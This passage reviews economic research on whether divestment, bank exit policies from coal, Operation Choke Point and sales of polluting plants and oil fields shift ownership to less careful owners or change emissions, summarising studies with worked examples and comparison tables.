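Hong and Kacperczyk's findings about ownership do not depend on how this argument about returns is resolved. The two researchers used the holdings that American institutions managing at least $100 million must report. Between 1980 and 2006, these institutions owned about 23 percent of a typical alcohol, tobacco or gambling company, and 28 percent of a comparable company in another consumer industry. The gap fluctuated over the period but did not steadily widen.

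The shortfall was concentrated among banks, insurers, pension plans and universities. Up to 1997, the last year with reliable data on types of institution, they together held 2.7 percentage points less of a shunned company than of a similar one. Mutual funds and independent advisers, a group that includes hedge funds, held 1.1 points less, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The rest of the shares must have belonged to owners who did not have to report their holdings, mainly individuals and small investment firms.

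More recent data on tobacco show a similar pattern. *Who owns tobacco stocks?* (Blitz and Swinkels, 2021), whose summary is reproduced by The Evidence-Based Investor, compared the owners of tobacco companies with the owners of their peers. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, held relatively little tobacco. American and British asset managers held relatively more, as did owners who do not appear in public records. Index funds held tobacco in proportion to its size in the market. A few well-known active investors had taken large positions.

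This is the most direct evidence that selling on moral grounds changes who owns a company. It partly supports the first step in the claim, that the buyer is less cautious than the seller. Hong and Kacperczyk think pension funds and universities avoid these shares because they answer to many people and their holdings are public, so protesters can embarrass them. A private investor can own a casino company without anyone knowing. The two groups therefore differ in their exposure to criticism, but they might care equally about gambling addiction. Even so, campaigners may find it harder to influence a secretive owner later.

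The shift was also modest, at about 5 percent of a typical company's shares after decades of disapproval. The comparison doesn't track individual trades, so it can't show what kind of buyer bought a particular pension fund's shares.

For *Divestment From Fossil Fuels*, Trouvé and Naef assembled 30 million records of investors' holdings in 312 companies from 2004 to 2021 to check whether investors had actually sold, rather than rely on announcements, and found that some had. Sixteen Catholic investors sold out of fossil-fuel companies in the three months after Pope Francis called for action on the climate in 2015. In these records, 84 percent of Britain's public pension funds had left the industry. Harvard had sold nearly all its recorded holdings by 2008, before the fossil-fuel campaign began, though the financial crisis may have been the reason.

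Very few large investors sold permanently, and most sales were temporary and followed falls in the oil price. Governments also kept large stakes. Norway owned 69 percent of the oil company Equinor, and Saudi Arabia owned more than 94 percent of Saudi Aramco. When a state already owns a majority, a pension fund's sale can't change who controls the company.

The records have gaps, and Trouvé and Naef warn that a holding too small to report can look like one the investor has sold. In their data, Ireland's fund appears to have dropped all 143 of its fossil-fuel positions in late 2016, but Gas Outlook dates its sales to 2018 and 2019. Such errors matter less for the largest investors, whose holdings stay well above the reporting threshold.

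### From a lower price to control

A lower share price makes votes cheaper to buy, but does not itself transfer them to new owners. If shares trade at a discount of 15 to 20 percent, the range that Hong and Kacperczyk found for tobacco, alcohol and gambling, $1 billion buys about 18 to 25 percent more of them. Either a ruthless investor or a safety-minded one could use that discount to build a controlling stake, but no event study records whether either did.

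The share price also doesn't show whether the company behaves differently. Hong and Kacperczyk did find that the shunned companies relied more on borrowing than similar companies did. They see this as a response to low share prices, since lenders attract less public attention than shareholders. But borrowing more only changes where a company gets its money, and doesn't mean that it sells fewer cigarettes.

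Tobacco companies had little need for new shareholders. According to *Do tobacco share owners finance the tobacco business?*, investors in tobacco shares provided no new capital for expansion over two decades. Instead, the companies paid money to shareholders by buying back shares.

Buybacks complicate the question of who replaces a divesting investor, because the company itself can buy the shares. Suppose a founder owns 40 of a company's 100 shares, and the company buys and cancels 20 that ethical investors want to sell. The founder now owns 40 of the remaining 80 shares and has half the votes instead of 40 percent, without having bought any shares. The lower the share price, the less the company has to spend on the buyback.

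## Studies of lenders and investors refusing new money

Refusing to lend to a company or buy its new shares leaves it without that money until someone else provides it, whereas selling existing shares does not. The effect on control depends on the kind of finance. A bank that refuses a loan has no votes to pass on, but it gives up the chance to set conditions in the loan contract that a less cautious lender might leave out. If an investor declines new shares, whoever buys them instead gets the votes that come with them.

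A refusal hurts a company less if it can easily find other money. *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, by Darmouni (2020), describes switching lenders as rare and costly. A bank that has lent to a company for years knows things about it that other banks don't, so if that bank stops lending, the others may suspect that it has found something wrong. But Darmouni estimated that this problem was too small to explain the credit crunch in the American market for syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. A bank that publicly stops lending to a whole industry may raise even less suspicion, since other banks can see that its reason isn't the borrower's finances.

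### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Coal companies borrow heavily to build mines and power stations that take decades to pay for themselves, and banks arrange most of that borrowing. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, identified 82 banks that announced limits on coal financing between 2014 and 2021. Banks with such policies had previously provided 60 percent of the industry's debt.

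Some of the policies ruled out very little. Green and Vallee listed 14 kinds of financing, such as a loan to an existing client for expanding a mine, and scored each bank by the fraction it banned. The Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out financing for new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops, scored 0.14. Barclays, which is also phasing out general lending to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal, scored 0.93 for its policy at its strictest.

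They then calculated how exposed each coal company was to these policies:

exposure = sum over all its banks of (bank's share of the company's 2009–2013 borrowing × strength of the bank's policy)

A miner that had borrowed half its money from a bank scoring 0.93 and half from one scoring 0.14 would have an exposure of 0.535. The borrowing shares date from before the policies, so a company could not lower its exposure by changing banks later. Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country and year, so a national slump in coal would not distort the result. They also found that the same company borrowed less from banks with strict policies than from its other banks in the same year. A company that wanted less money would probably have borrowed less from all of them.

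Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed, a typical gap between companies, issued about 20 percent less debt a year. In Green and Vallee's September 2024 update, the estimate was about 15 percent. Small companies, miners and companies that depended most on coal lost the most. Borrowing from banks without coal policies did not rise by a statistically detectable amount, and neither did sales of new shares. The update shows slightly more borrowing from lenders other than banks, but the evidence is weak and the increase did not make up for the fall in debt.

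Some borrowers did replace part of the money they lost. When the American coal company CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line, nine banks, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, withdrew a total of about $280 million. Green and Vallee attribute some of the withdrawals to the banks' coal policies. Four existing lenders increased their commitments and five new ones joined, including City National Bank of West Virginia. Together they added about $140 million, which left CONSOL with $260 million. These lenders may have cared less about coal's harms than the banks that withdrew, but they replaced only half the money and gained no shareholder votes.

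The loss of credit also affected power plants. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year. That would raise a yearly closure rate of 2 percent to about 2.8 percent. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015. Plants that stayed open emitted less, probably because they ran less, and their carbon intensity did not change.

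Green and Vallee's early draft estimated that the banks' policies prevented about one gigaton of emissions, without subtracting emissions from the power that replaced coal. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction at 0.62 gigatons.

The effect on the whole industry may have been smaller than these comparisons suggest. If a less exposed company expanded when its exposed competitor shrank, part of the measured difference is business that moved from one to the other. Green and Vallee also matched plants to owners using a database released in 2022. If exposed companies had sold their healthier plants by then, the ones they still owned would have been more likely to close anyway.

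### Operation Choke Point

Companies in several other unpopular industries replaced their lenders with little trouble. In early 2013, the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which used subpoenas and the threat of sanctions to press banks to drop legal businesses that the department considered high-risk, including gun dealers, tobacco sellers, online gambling sites and escort services. The department ended the programme in 2017 after protests from Congress.

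In *Defunding Controversial Industries*, Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024) treated the programme as a natural experiment because the department put pressure on only some banks, and at different times. Before the programme began, those banks were similar to the others in size, profitability and lending to the targeted industries. The researchers used confidential Federal Reserve records of large banks' loans over $1 million between 2012 and 2016, covering 5,670 companies in those industries.

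As the government wanted, the targeted banks cut the credit available to small and medium-sized companies, by about 10 percent. Large companies saw no significant change. Affected companies became nearly twice as likely to lose an account at a targeted bank in a given quarter, but they started new relationships with other banks 74 percent more often than before.

The average company ended up with as much credit as before, at about the same interest rate, and its profits and investment did not change. Smaller companies often had to accept shorter loans or pledge more collateral, and those already deep in debt lost a modest amount of credit. Large, profitable companies increased their credit lines, perhaps in case lenders dropped them later.

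A bank that took on a gun dealer was not necessarily less cautious than the bank that had dropped it, since the government had threatened only the bank that dropped the dealer. The borrowers' investment did not change, so there is little sign that the new lenders made them behave differently.

In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, Billy Xu, one of the economists, compares the programme to turning off one tap in a row of running taps. The result might have been different if regulators had pressed every bank, though Sachdeva and colleagues note that foreign banks and other lenders could still have provided loans. The study excluded financial companies, so its findings do not cover payday lenders, who were among the programme's main targets.

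### Divestment pledges and money for oil and gas

In *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (2021), Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues compared syndicated loans and new share and bond issues across 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. In countries where institutions had made more pledges to divest from oil and gas, domestic oil and gas companies raised less money. The association was stronger in countries with stricter environmental policies.

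According to Compare the Market, a price-comparison site, the researchers analysed 19,057 fundraising deals and accounted for national wealth, remaining fossil-fuel reserves, environmental laws and subsidies. Accounting for these factors doesn't show that the pledges caused the fall. When a country's public turns against oil, that may lead both universities to pledge to divest and banks to lend less.

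Some of the money seems to have moved abroad. Cojoianu and colleagues found that banks in countries with strict environmental policies provided more finance to foreign oil and gas companies. If those companies operate under weaker rules, refusing new money at home could help a less careful producer expand without anyone selling shares. Ascui told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) that global oil and gas finance had still grown by more than 8 percent a year since 2008, a rate at which it doubles about every nine years.

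### Why coal companies struggled and gun dealers did not

The most obvious difference between the two cases is how many lenders left. Banks that had provided most of the coal industry's debt adopted policies against financing coal, while Operation Choke Point left many banks free to take on the business that others dropped.

How easily a borrower can replace a lender also depends on the kind of loan. A gun dealer who needs a few million dollars to buy inventory can probably go to another bank in the same city. A new coal power station needs far more money, from lenders who can judge a project that will run for decades. Fewer banks can do that, and a long relationship with one of them is harder to replace.

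A company that can pay for its plans from profits doesn't need a bank. Tobacco companies were in roughly this position during the two decades when they raised no new capital from shareholders. Coal companies depend on debt, so losing lenders hurts them more than it would hurt a cigarette maker or an AI developer that can raise billions by selling new shares.

Lenders with no ethical objection to coal may also have doubted its commercial prospects. By contrast, the banks in the Choke Point study rated the chance of default in the targeted industries at 2.1 percent, about the same as for comparable companies elsewhere, so those borrowers were attractive to any bank free to lend to them. If commercial doubts kept other banks away from coal, the same refusals might achieve much less against a growing industry.

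Refusals also have little effect if the banks give up little business. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) studied bank policies against coal mining that removes mountaintops. On average, neither lending nor this type of mining changed meaningfully. Wells Fargo noted in its policy that production from such mines had already fallen by more than 70 percent between 2008 and 2016, so refusing to finance them would have meant giving up little business. Green and Vallee found that, among banks with broader coal policies, those with stricter rules cut their coal financing more.

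Finally, a coal company may have less reason to close a plant if it expects banks to resume lending. Peyton (2025), in *Green Hushing in the Financial Sector*, reports that the six largest American banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, a group committed to cutting the emissions they finance, in late 2024 and early 2025. Leaving the alliance doesn't cancel a bank's coal policy, but it may lead borrowers to expect that the bank will lend to them again.

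### When expensive capital makes a company dirtier

A company short of money might close an old plant, but it might instead keep the plant running and put off replacing it with a cleaner one. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how companies' environmental impact changes when their cost of capital changes. They call this response the impact elasticity. In terms of emissions, it is

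change in emissions per $1 million of sales ÷ change in cost of capital

The researchers ranked American listed companies each year from 2002 to 2020 by their greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of sales, including emissions from the energy they bought. The dirtiest fifth emitted on average 257 times as much per dollar as the cleanest fifth, according to Powell's summary in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (2026). Dirty companies therefore have much more room to improve or get worse.

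Hartzmark and Shue illustrate this with two companies. In 2021, the insurer Travelers emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Eliminating all of Travelers' emissions would have saved less carbon than cutting Martin Marietta's by 1 percent. Martin Marietta had spent heavily on cleaner production, and its emissions per tonne of cement fell from 0.84 tonnes in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019. Reversing its efficiency gains since 2016 would add about a million tonnes a year, 30 times Travelers' total.

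A company's cost of capital often changes for reasons that could also affect its emissions, such as a fall in demand. Hartzmark and Shue therefore tested several kinds of change in that cost. For example, they used each company's share price and expected profits to estimate the return investors were demanding. They also compared companies by how much of their long-term debt fell due during the 2007 credit crisis, when replacing it was expensive.

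In every test, high-emission companies emitted more per dollar of sales when their cost of capital rose. A rise of one percentage point went with about 6.2 more tonnes per $1 million of sales, or four to five tonnes under other measures of the cost of capital. Low-emission companies showed no statistically significant response.

Hartzmark and Shue explain this by when the profits arrive. Cleaner production usually requires new equipment that takes years to pay for itself, while an old plant brings in cash now. Suppose a cement maker can spend the same amount on either of two projects. Patching up an old kiln would pay $100 million in one year, and building a cleaner kiln would pay $150 million in five years. The value today of each payment is

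value today = payment ÷ (1 + cost of capital)^years

At a cost of capital of 10 percent, the clean kiln is worth $93.1 million today and the old one $90.9 million. At 11 percent, the values fall to $89.0 million and $90.1 million, so the company patches up the old kiln. A company close to bankruptcy has a stronger reason to choose quick cash, because it may not survive long enough to benefit from the cleaner plant. Hartzmark and Shue cite research showing that oil and gas companies in financial distress brought drilling forward at the expense of long-run returns.

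The cement maker could have the same shareholders throughout, so financial pressure can make a company behave worse without any change of owner. This can happen even where a founder holds a majority of the votes, so that no outside investor's sale could affect control. If a company becomes more reckless after a divestment campaign, that doesn't by itself show that less cautious owners are responsible.

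### How much harm the pressure could do

The harm is small if divestment barely changes the cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue take no position on whether divestment has changed it. Combining their estimate with Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.44 basis point change gives an increase of about 27 kilograms of emissions per $1 million of sales. That is about 0.002 percent of the 1,309 tonnes that a typical high-emission company emits per $1 million of sales in Hartzmark and Shue's calculations.

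Another objection is that a company can emit more per dollar of sales but less in total if it sells less. In the *Climate Capitalists* model, cheaper capital for clean machinery lets cleaner companies cut their prices and take customers from dirtier ones. Green and Vallee's findings on coal companies also support this objection more than they support Hartzmark and Shue's theory. As credit became scarce, the companies closed plants and emitted less, and the carbon intensity of their plants did not rise.

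Powell describes a calculation in which Hartzmark and Shue account for lost sales. It assumes that a clean company and a dirty one each have annual sales of $35 billion, and that capital becomes one percentage point more expensive for the dirty company than for the clean one. If the two are in different industries, such as software and cement, few customers can switch and total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. If they compete in the same industry, customers switch more easily and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Whether pressure helps or harms therefore depends on how readily customers switch. Both changes are less than 0.2 percent of the dirty company's annual emissions, which are about 46 million tonnes.

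A company might also cut its pollution to attract investors again, as in Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's model. Hartzmark and Shue mostly measured changes in the cost of capital that did not depend on whether companies reformed, so companies might respond differently to a boycott that would end if they did. Hartzmark and Shue accept that such a boycott could work in theory, but they found that sustainable investors gave dirty companies little reason to reform. Sustainable funds rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easiest for companies that emit very little. Even the cleanest companies in high-emission industries made up a smaller share of these funds than of the market, so a cement maker that paid for cleaner kilns could not count on these investors to buy its shares.

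## Where sold power plants and oil fields went, and what the buyers did

Most research on what new owners do covers companies that sold plants or oil fields while investors were pressing them to look greener, and little of it covers investors who sold shares. The buyer of a whole refinery decides how to run it, so researchers can look directly at how cautious the buyer is and how much pollution follows. If new owners with full control run a plant no worse than the old ones did, the buyer of a small shareholding is unlikely to make a company much worse. But if they run it worse, that doesn't show that the buyer of a small shareholding would do the same, because a small shareholder doesn't control the company.

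### American refineries, chemical plants and steelworks

A company under pressure over a dirty plant can clean it up, close it or sell it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that pressure encouraged selling the most. Their index of pressure combined whether agencies rated the company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, the share of it that pension funds owned, the politics of the area around its headquarters, and its past environmental incidents. A company one standard deviation higher on this index was 54 percent more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9 to 31 percent more likely to close one or to step up its efforts to cut pollution.

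The three economists then followed 888 sales of polluting plants between 2000 and 2020. They matched the deals to the Toxic Release Inventory, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tracks each plant's emissions.

The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be private companies, 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating, 5.4 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican county, and 5.2 points more likely to have no recorded environmental incidents. Duchin and colleagues call these differences large compared with the averages for all companies. But gaps of about five points also suggest that many plants went to companies much like the ones that sold them.

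A buyer that faces less pressure is not necessarily less cautious. A clean incident record could mean that the buyer runs its plants carefully, or that nobody was watching. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu says the buyers' advantage was that they attracted less scrutiny, and that they were not necessarily better at making the plants productive or greener.

To see whether the sale itself changed anything, Duchin and colleagues compared sold plants with plants that stayed with their owners:

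effect of a sale = change in pollution at sold plants − change in pollution at unsold plants

The economists found no difference, and efforts to reduce pollution didn't differ either. They acknowledge that companies may have kept the plants they could clean up and sold the ones they couldn't, which would weaken the comparison. Buyers might also have cut production at their other plants after taking on a new one. So the economists added up pollution across all the plants of both buyers and sellers, and the total did not fall after the sales.

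This result counts against both the hope that the plants would go to cleaner operators and the fear that less cautious owners would make things worse. The buyers had complete control of the plants and were under less pressure, yet they did not pollute more on average. Perhaps the sellers had never done much to restrain the pollution, or perhaps a plant's equipment determines most of its pollution, regardless of who owns it. The average could also hide some plants that got much worse and others that improved.

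Xu also told Moist that the market is splitting into a sector that appears to get greener and one that keeps getting dirtier. This can happen even if no plant changes how much it pollutes. Suppose a listed company has two plants, which release 10 and 90 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year, and it sells the dirtier one to a private company whose only other plant releases 20 tonnes. The listed company's total drops from 100 tonnes to 10, the private company's rises from 20 to 110, and the combined total stays at 120.

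The sellers benefited from the sales. Their environmental ratings rose by 160 percent on average and their overall ESG ratings by 103 percent. The average chance of EPA enforcement action was 7 percent, and the sellers' chance fell by roughly 5 percentage points. They also spent less on fines and clean-ups. Their shares earned higher returns after the sales, especially when they had sold their dirtiest plants. On investor calls after a sale, the companies were much more likely than at other times to talk about improvements in their environmental policies.

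Buyers often already had supply contracts or joint ventures with the seller, or set them up after the sale. Xu explained to Moist that losing a plant disrupts production, so a company looks for a friendly buyer who will keep selling it the output. A seller who remains the plant's main customer may keep some say over how it operates, so even selling a whole factory may not fully transfer control.

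Buyers got a discount, which was larger for plants that polluted more. Buyers of the dirtiest plants gained roughly $400 million more in stock market value than the sellers did, though this figure can only include buyers with listed shares. This partly supports the worry, which Davies and Van Wesep modelled, that the owners who mind harm least end up richer. But these deals were for entire plants, which have few possible buyers, and the discount on a widely traded share could be far smaller.

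### Emissions that changed owners after the Paris Agreement

Large companies outside the United States also sold polluting assets. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024) studied how companies worldwide cut their carbon emissions after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. They estimate that these sales moved emissions equivalent to 369 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from large, mostly European companies under investor pressure to companies that attract less attention.

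In an earlier, 2023 version of the paper, Berg and colleagues calculated that large emitters had cut their emissions by 11 to 15 percent relative to less prominent listed companies. Most of that cut came from selling polluting assets, and none of the increase in divestment came from closing them. The chance that a large emitter would divest such assets rose by 9 percentage points, or more than 75 percent, which implies it started a little under 12 percent. The economists found no sign that these companies were doing more to reduce emissions in other ways.

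The 369 million tonnes are emissions that one company used to report and another company now causes. Total emissions could have risen, fallen or stayed the same after the sale. Berg and colleagues describe the assets as shifting from Europe to the rest of the world, but a power station stays in the same place, under the same local emissions rules, when its owner changes. Darmouni and Zhang (2024) note in *Brown Capital (Re)Allocation* that the buyers were also hard to identify because the data cover only listed companies. The estimate is good evidence that assets moved away from the companies that investors watch most closely, but it is not evidence of how the new owners ran them.

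### Oil and gas fields

The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, tried to judge the buyers' intentions by their public promises. For *Transferred Emissions* (Malek, Baxter and colleagues), its researchers used a commercial database of oil and gas field deals from 2017 to 2021 to check which buyers and sellers had promised to limit flaring, cut methane or reach net-zero emissions. Flaring burns off gas that comes up with the oil, which wastes fuel and releases carbon dioxide and unburned methane.

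InvestmentNews' *‘Net zero’ oil firms are selling their dirty assets to private market* (2022) gives the counts for 2021 in both directions:

| Type of commitment | Deals from companies with it to companies without it | Deals the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Limit flaring | 62 | 21 |
| Cut methane | 50 | 14 |
| Reach net zero | 34 | 9 |

One deal can appear in more than one row. When a field moved between a company with a promise and a company without one, the buyer was the company without one about 75 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the type of promise. But about 83 percent of the 498 deals that year did not change whether the owner had promised to limit flaring, and in most deals neither side had made any commitment.

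Over the five years, 886 deals also moved fields from listed to private companies, while 541 did the reverse. Only 4 of the 2,995 deals transferred a field from a listed company to a private one with stronger commitments. Malek and colleagues admit that some private companies may have unpublished plans.

They applied the climate promises that companies had made by early 2022 to every deal since 2017, so a company that first set a net-zero target in 2021 counts as a net-zero seller in 2017. This affects the 2021 figures less. A bigger problem is that companies with climate promises tend to have the most to sell. Shell, Repsol, Chevron and ExxonMobil were among the top sellers, and large oil companies sell ageing fields to smaller specialists for ordinary commercial reasons. Occidental, for example, sold $9.2 billion of assets in 2021 to help pay down its debt. Similar sales to companies without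 such promises might have happened even if no investor had complained about the climate.

A promise is also only a promise, so Malek and colleagues examined three sales to see what the buyers did.

The clearest change was at the Umuechem field in Nigeria's Niger Delta, which Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold in January 2021 to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, a company with private-equity backing. Satellites had detected almost no routine flaring there since 2013. After the sale, the field flared about 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week. The new owner wanted to triple oil production in the area, so the extra flaring may have come partly from its decision to pump more oil.

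The second sale, in Texas, is much weaker evidence, although Malek and colleagues present it as another case of higher flaring. Oasis Petroleum sold more than 100 wells in the Delaware Basin to Percussion Petroleum in March 2021. In the six months before the sale, Oasis flared 11.7 percent of its gas there, compared with 4.0 percent for a group of similar producers and 1.5 percent for the basin as a whole. In the six months afterwards, flaring at the wells did not fundamentally change under Percussion. The similar producers didn't improve either, although the basin's average fell by 38 percent, to 0.93 percent. Oasis had not been a careful owner of these wells, despite its good record in North Dakota.

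In July 2021, Apache sold about 2,100 West Texas wells to Slant Operating. Of these, 859 were inactive, and inactive wells leak methane until someone plugs them. Apache had been plugging an average of 169 wells a year in the region. Slant had averaged about seven a year over the previous decade, and at that rate it would take more than 120 years to plug the inactive wells. It had plugged two since the purchase. Slant could speed up, but it would probably have to do so a great deal to match Apache.

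Malek and colleagues chose all three cases from sales they already considered risky, based on where good data existed, and they say the cases don't represent oil and gas deals in general. They didn't examine any sale to a company with stronger commitments. The Umuechem case shows that conduct can get much worse after a sale, but the American plant study suggests that it usually doesn't.

One recommendation is that sellers write environmental standards into the contract. Shell can do this when it sells an oil field because it chooses the buyer. A pension fund that sells shares through a stock exchange has no contract with the buyer, so it can't set such terms.

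### Coal power stations in Europe

Darmouni and Zhang tested whether listed companies were selling polluting assets to private buyers in coal, the industry where this might seem most likely. Their data covered 356 coal power stations in the European Union and Britain from 2015 to 2022. They traced each station through the company that owned it to that company's shareholders, whom they sorted into investors in listed companies, private investors and governments.

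Private investors' share of coal emissions rose from 9 to 21 percent. The share of investors in listed companies fell from 45 to 36 percent, and governments' share fell by about 3 points. On those figures alone, listed companies appear to have sold their power stations to private ones.

But an owner's share of emissions can fall either because it sells power stations or because the ones it keeps emit less. Suppose there are two power stations, each emitting 50 tonnes, and listed investors own one of them. If they sell half of it, their share of emissions falls from 50 to 25 percent, but the total is still 100 tonnes. If they keep it and run it half as much, their share falls to 33 percent and the total falls to 75 tonnes. Darmouni and Zhang separated the two effects by calculating how the shares would have moved if only ownership had changed, and then if only each station's weight in the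 total had changed.

The listed investors closed their stations or ran them less, faster than any other owners, rather than selling them. Without any change of ownership, their share would still have fallen by 7 percentage points, and the private investors' share would have risen by only 1. The private investors had bought their stations from governments, which were also the slowest to scale down the stations they kept.

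Darmouni and Zhang checked whether this only reflected older power stations or different countries, and the pattern remained. Circumstances probably still explain part of it. Poland got 80 percent of its electricity from coal in 2015, and its government could not have shut power stations as quickly as a German company could.

Their method also hints at how the buyers behaved. The calculation leaves a remainder, which grows when the share of total emissions coming from stations that change hands rises or falls. That remainder was usually small, which suggests that emissions from the sold stations fell at roughly the same pace as emissions from coal power generally. If so, the private buyers weren't unusually reckless, though they cut emissions more slowly than listed owners probably would have.

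### Why a government would sell to a less careful owner

The largest sale was by Vattenfall, Sweden's state-owned power company. In 2016, it announced the sale of most of its German coal power stations to EPH, which is almost entirely owned by the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský. Vattenfall said it wanted to improve its carbon profile. When reporters asked how the sale helped the climate if it only changed the stations' owner, Vattenfall's chief executive replied that whether coal stations ran was a matter for politicians. EPH's emissions rose over the period, while the German company RWE's fell sharply.

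Darmouni and Zhang explain such sales with a model in which an owner chooses among three options:

keep: profit − owner's concern about the emissions

close: 0

sell: price − θ × owner's concern about the emissions

θ (theta) measures how much the owner still minds a power station's emissions after selling it. Suppose a station will earn $10 million, the owner would pay $15 million to be rid of its emissions, and a private buyer offers $6 million. Keeping the station is worth −$5 million to the owner. If θ is 0, selling is worth $6 million, so the owner sells and the station keeps burning coal. If θ is 0.5, selling is worth −$1.5 million, so the owner closes the station.

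So an owner can care a great deal about pollution and still do nothing to reduce it, if it cares only about pollution from its own assets. The Swedish state seems to have been in roughly that position in Germany. The same is true of a university that cares more about avoiding ties to coal than about reducing its use.

A sale also depends on how much the buyer can borrow. In the example, the buyer can offer only $6 million because lenders will lend against only part of the station's future profits. If they would lend against all of them, the buyer could pay $10 million, and even the owner with a θ of 0.5 would sell the station instead of closing it. Scarce credit therefore prevents some sales, which is another reason why the bank policies that Green and Vallee studied were associated with more closures. When Darmouni and Zhang ran their model with easy credit, and with listed investors who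 cared as little about sold stations as foreign governments did, total emissions fell by 12 percentage points less.

Selling American plants may have led to more pollution than closing them would have, even though the plants did not pollute more after a sale. If the old owner would have closed a plant, a buyer who runs it exactly as before causes pollution that closure would have prevented. Comparing the plant's pollution before and after the sale, or with that of plants that stayed open, can't detect that difference. In the American data, pressure also made closures somewhat more likely, so a few of the 888 plants might have shut if nobody had bought them.

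STEAG, a power company owned by several German cities, promised in 2023 to close its coal power stations by the middle of 2026. Three months later the cities agreed to sell it to Asterion, a private-equity investor. IEEFA, an energy research institute that favours moving away from coal, reported in *STEAG's Uncertain and Slow Decarbonisation Strategy* that Asterion supported the government's national plan to end coal power but had made no explicit commitment to STEAG's earlier date. IEEFA thought the stations could run beyond 2030.

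The next owner may also be a government. When Uniper, which had taken over the German utility E.ON's fossil-fuel power stations, could no longer pay for gas in 2022, Germany nationalised it to protect the energy supply, at a cost of about 8 billion euros. In 2023, Poland announced a plan to buy the coal power stations of its listed utilities for nearly $4 billion. The head of PGE, the largest of them, said that giving up coal would help the company get finance for other investments. Banks and investors had made coal expensive for PGE to own, and the likely buyer was the state, which alone could use taxes to pay for it. According to Darmouni and Zhang, such governments weigh the climate against jobs and reliable electricity, and often give those more weight than a private shareholder would.

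### Do private owners pollute more?

Findings on private ownership are mixed. In Europe, listed owners of coal power stations cut back faster than private ones, and also made most of the rare upgrades that let a station produce more electricity from the same emissions. In the United States, polluting plants went more often to private companies, and the plants' pollution did not change after the sale. The buyers in all three oil sales were backed by private equity. Flaring rose sharply at one field and stayed about the same at another.

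The researchers disagree partly because they compared different things. Duchin and colleagues followed plants through a change of owner, while Darmouni and Zhang mostly compared what different kinds of owner did with the stations they already had. Coal also attracts more attention than other pollution. Campaigners publish lists of companies that own coal power stations, which may have made it harder for a listed company to sell one without criticism. Darmouni and Zhang suggest this is why their results differ from the American ones, and note that research by Andonov and Rauh on American fossil-fuel power stations agrees with theirs.

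"Private" is also a broad category. The European figures put a billionaire who may keep a power station for decades in the same group as a private-equity fund that plans to sell it in five years, so they can't show whether one is worse than the other.

Outsiders find private owners harder to influence. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Selling Coal Plants Pays No Climate Dividends* (2020), a campaign briefing for banks and investors, argues that governments, customers and protesters have less leverage over an unlisted owner. It adds that when a power station is sold more than once, each seller may claim to have cut emissions even though the station is still running.

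### When investors sold the shares

A little research looks at shares instead of plants. In *International trade in brown shares and economic development*, Benink, Huizinga and colleagues combined data on companies' pollution with worldwide ownership records. They found that investors in poorer countries held relatively dirty companies, while those in richer countries held relatively clean ones. They call the investors in poorer countries backstop owners, who may limit what divestment in rich countries can achieve. But investors everywhere tend to buy shares in local companies, and heavy industry makes up more of many poorer economies, so this pattern could exist even if no one had divested. It also doesn't show whether those investors vote differently.

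The finding closest to the full claim concerns companies that dropped out of the MSCI ESG Leaders index, which some ethical index funds copy. According to the asset manager Mirova, which summarised the research, ESG index funds cut their stakes in these companies by 19.6 percent. The companies' toxic releases then rose by 28.7 percent relative to similar companies. They were also 8.3 percent more likely to open new polluting plants. This expansion accounted for the rise in releases, rather than any neglect of pollution controls. The effect was strongest where the asset manager BlackRock had held a large stake before the exclusion.

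This is the opposite of what should happen under the cost-of-capital argument, in which companies that lose investors build less. It is consistent with the finding by Goyal and colleagues that companies improved after joining an index. The loss of an influential shareholder could explain it, as could the loss of any reward for staying on the list, which would make a company care less about its record whoever held the shares. Index providers also remove companies because their ratings have slipped, so some of these companies may already have been planning the plants they later built. Mirova's summary doesn't identify who bought the shares, and a one-fifth fall in the holdings of ESG index funds could be a very small part of a company's votes.

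The evidence is stronger on who the buyers were than on what they did:

| Study | Who bought | Conduct afterwards | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchin and colleagues | Companies under less environmental pressure, more often private | Pollution changed no differently from pollution at unsold plants | Supports a less closely watched buyer; undermines worse conduct |
| Berg and colleagues | Less prominent companies, with ownership shifting out of Europe | No measurement of emissions after the sale | Supports a less closely watched buyer |
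| Malek and colleagues, deal counts | Companies without climate commitments, about three times as often as the reverse | No measurement | Supports a less cautious buyer, in a minority of deals |
| Malek and colleagues, three cases | Operators with private-equity backing | Much more flaring at one field, no clear change at another, very slow well-plugging at a third | Supports worse conduct in one case, and probably in the slow-plugging case |
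| Darmouni and Zhang | Private companies, buying from governments | Emissions at sold stations probably fell about as fast as the average; listed owners cut fastest | Supports harm where the seller would have closed the station; undermines the idea that listed owners mainly sell |
| Benink and colleagues | Investors in poorer countries hold the dirtier shares | No measurement | Weak support for a less cautious buyer |
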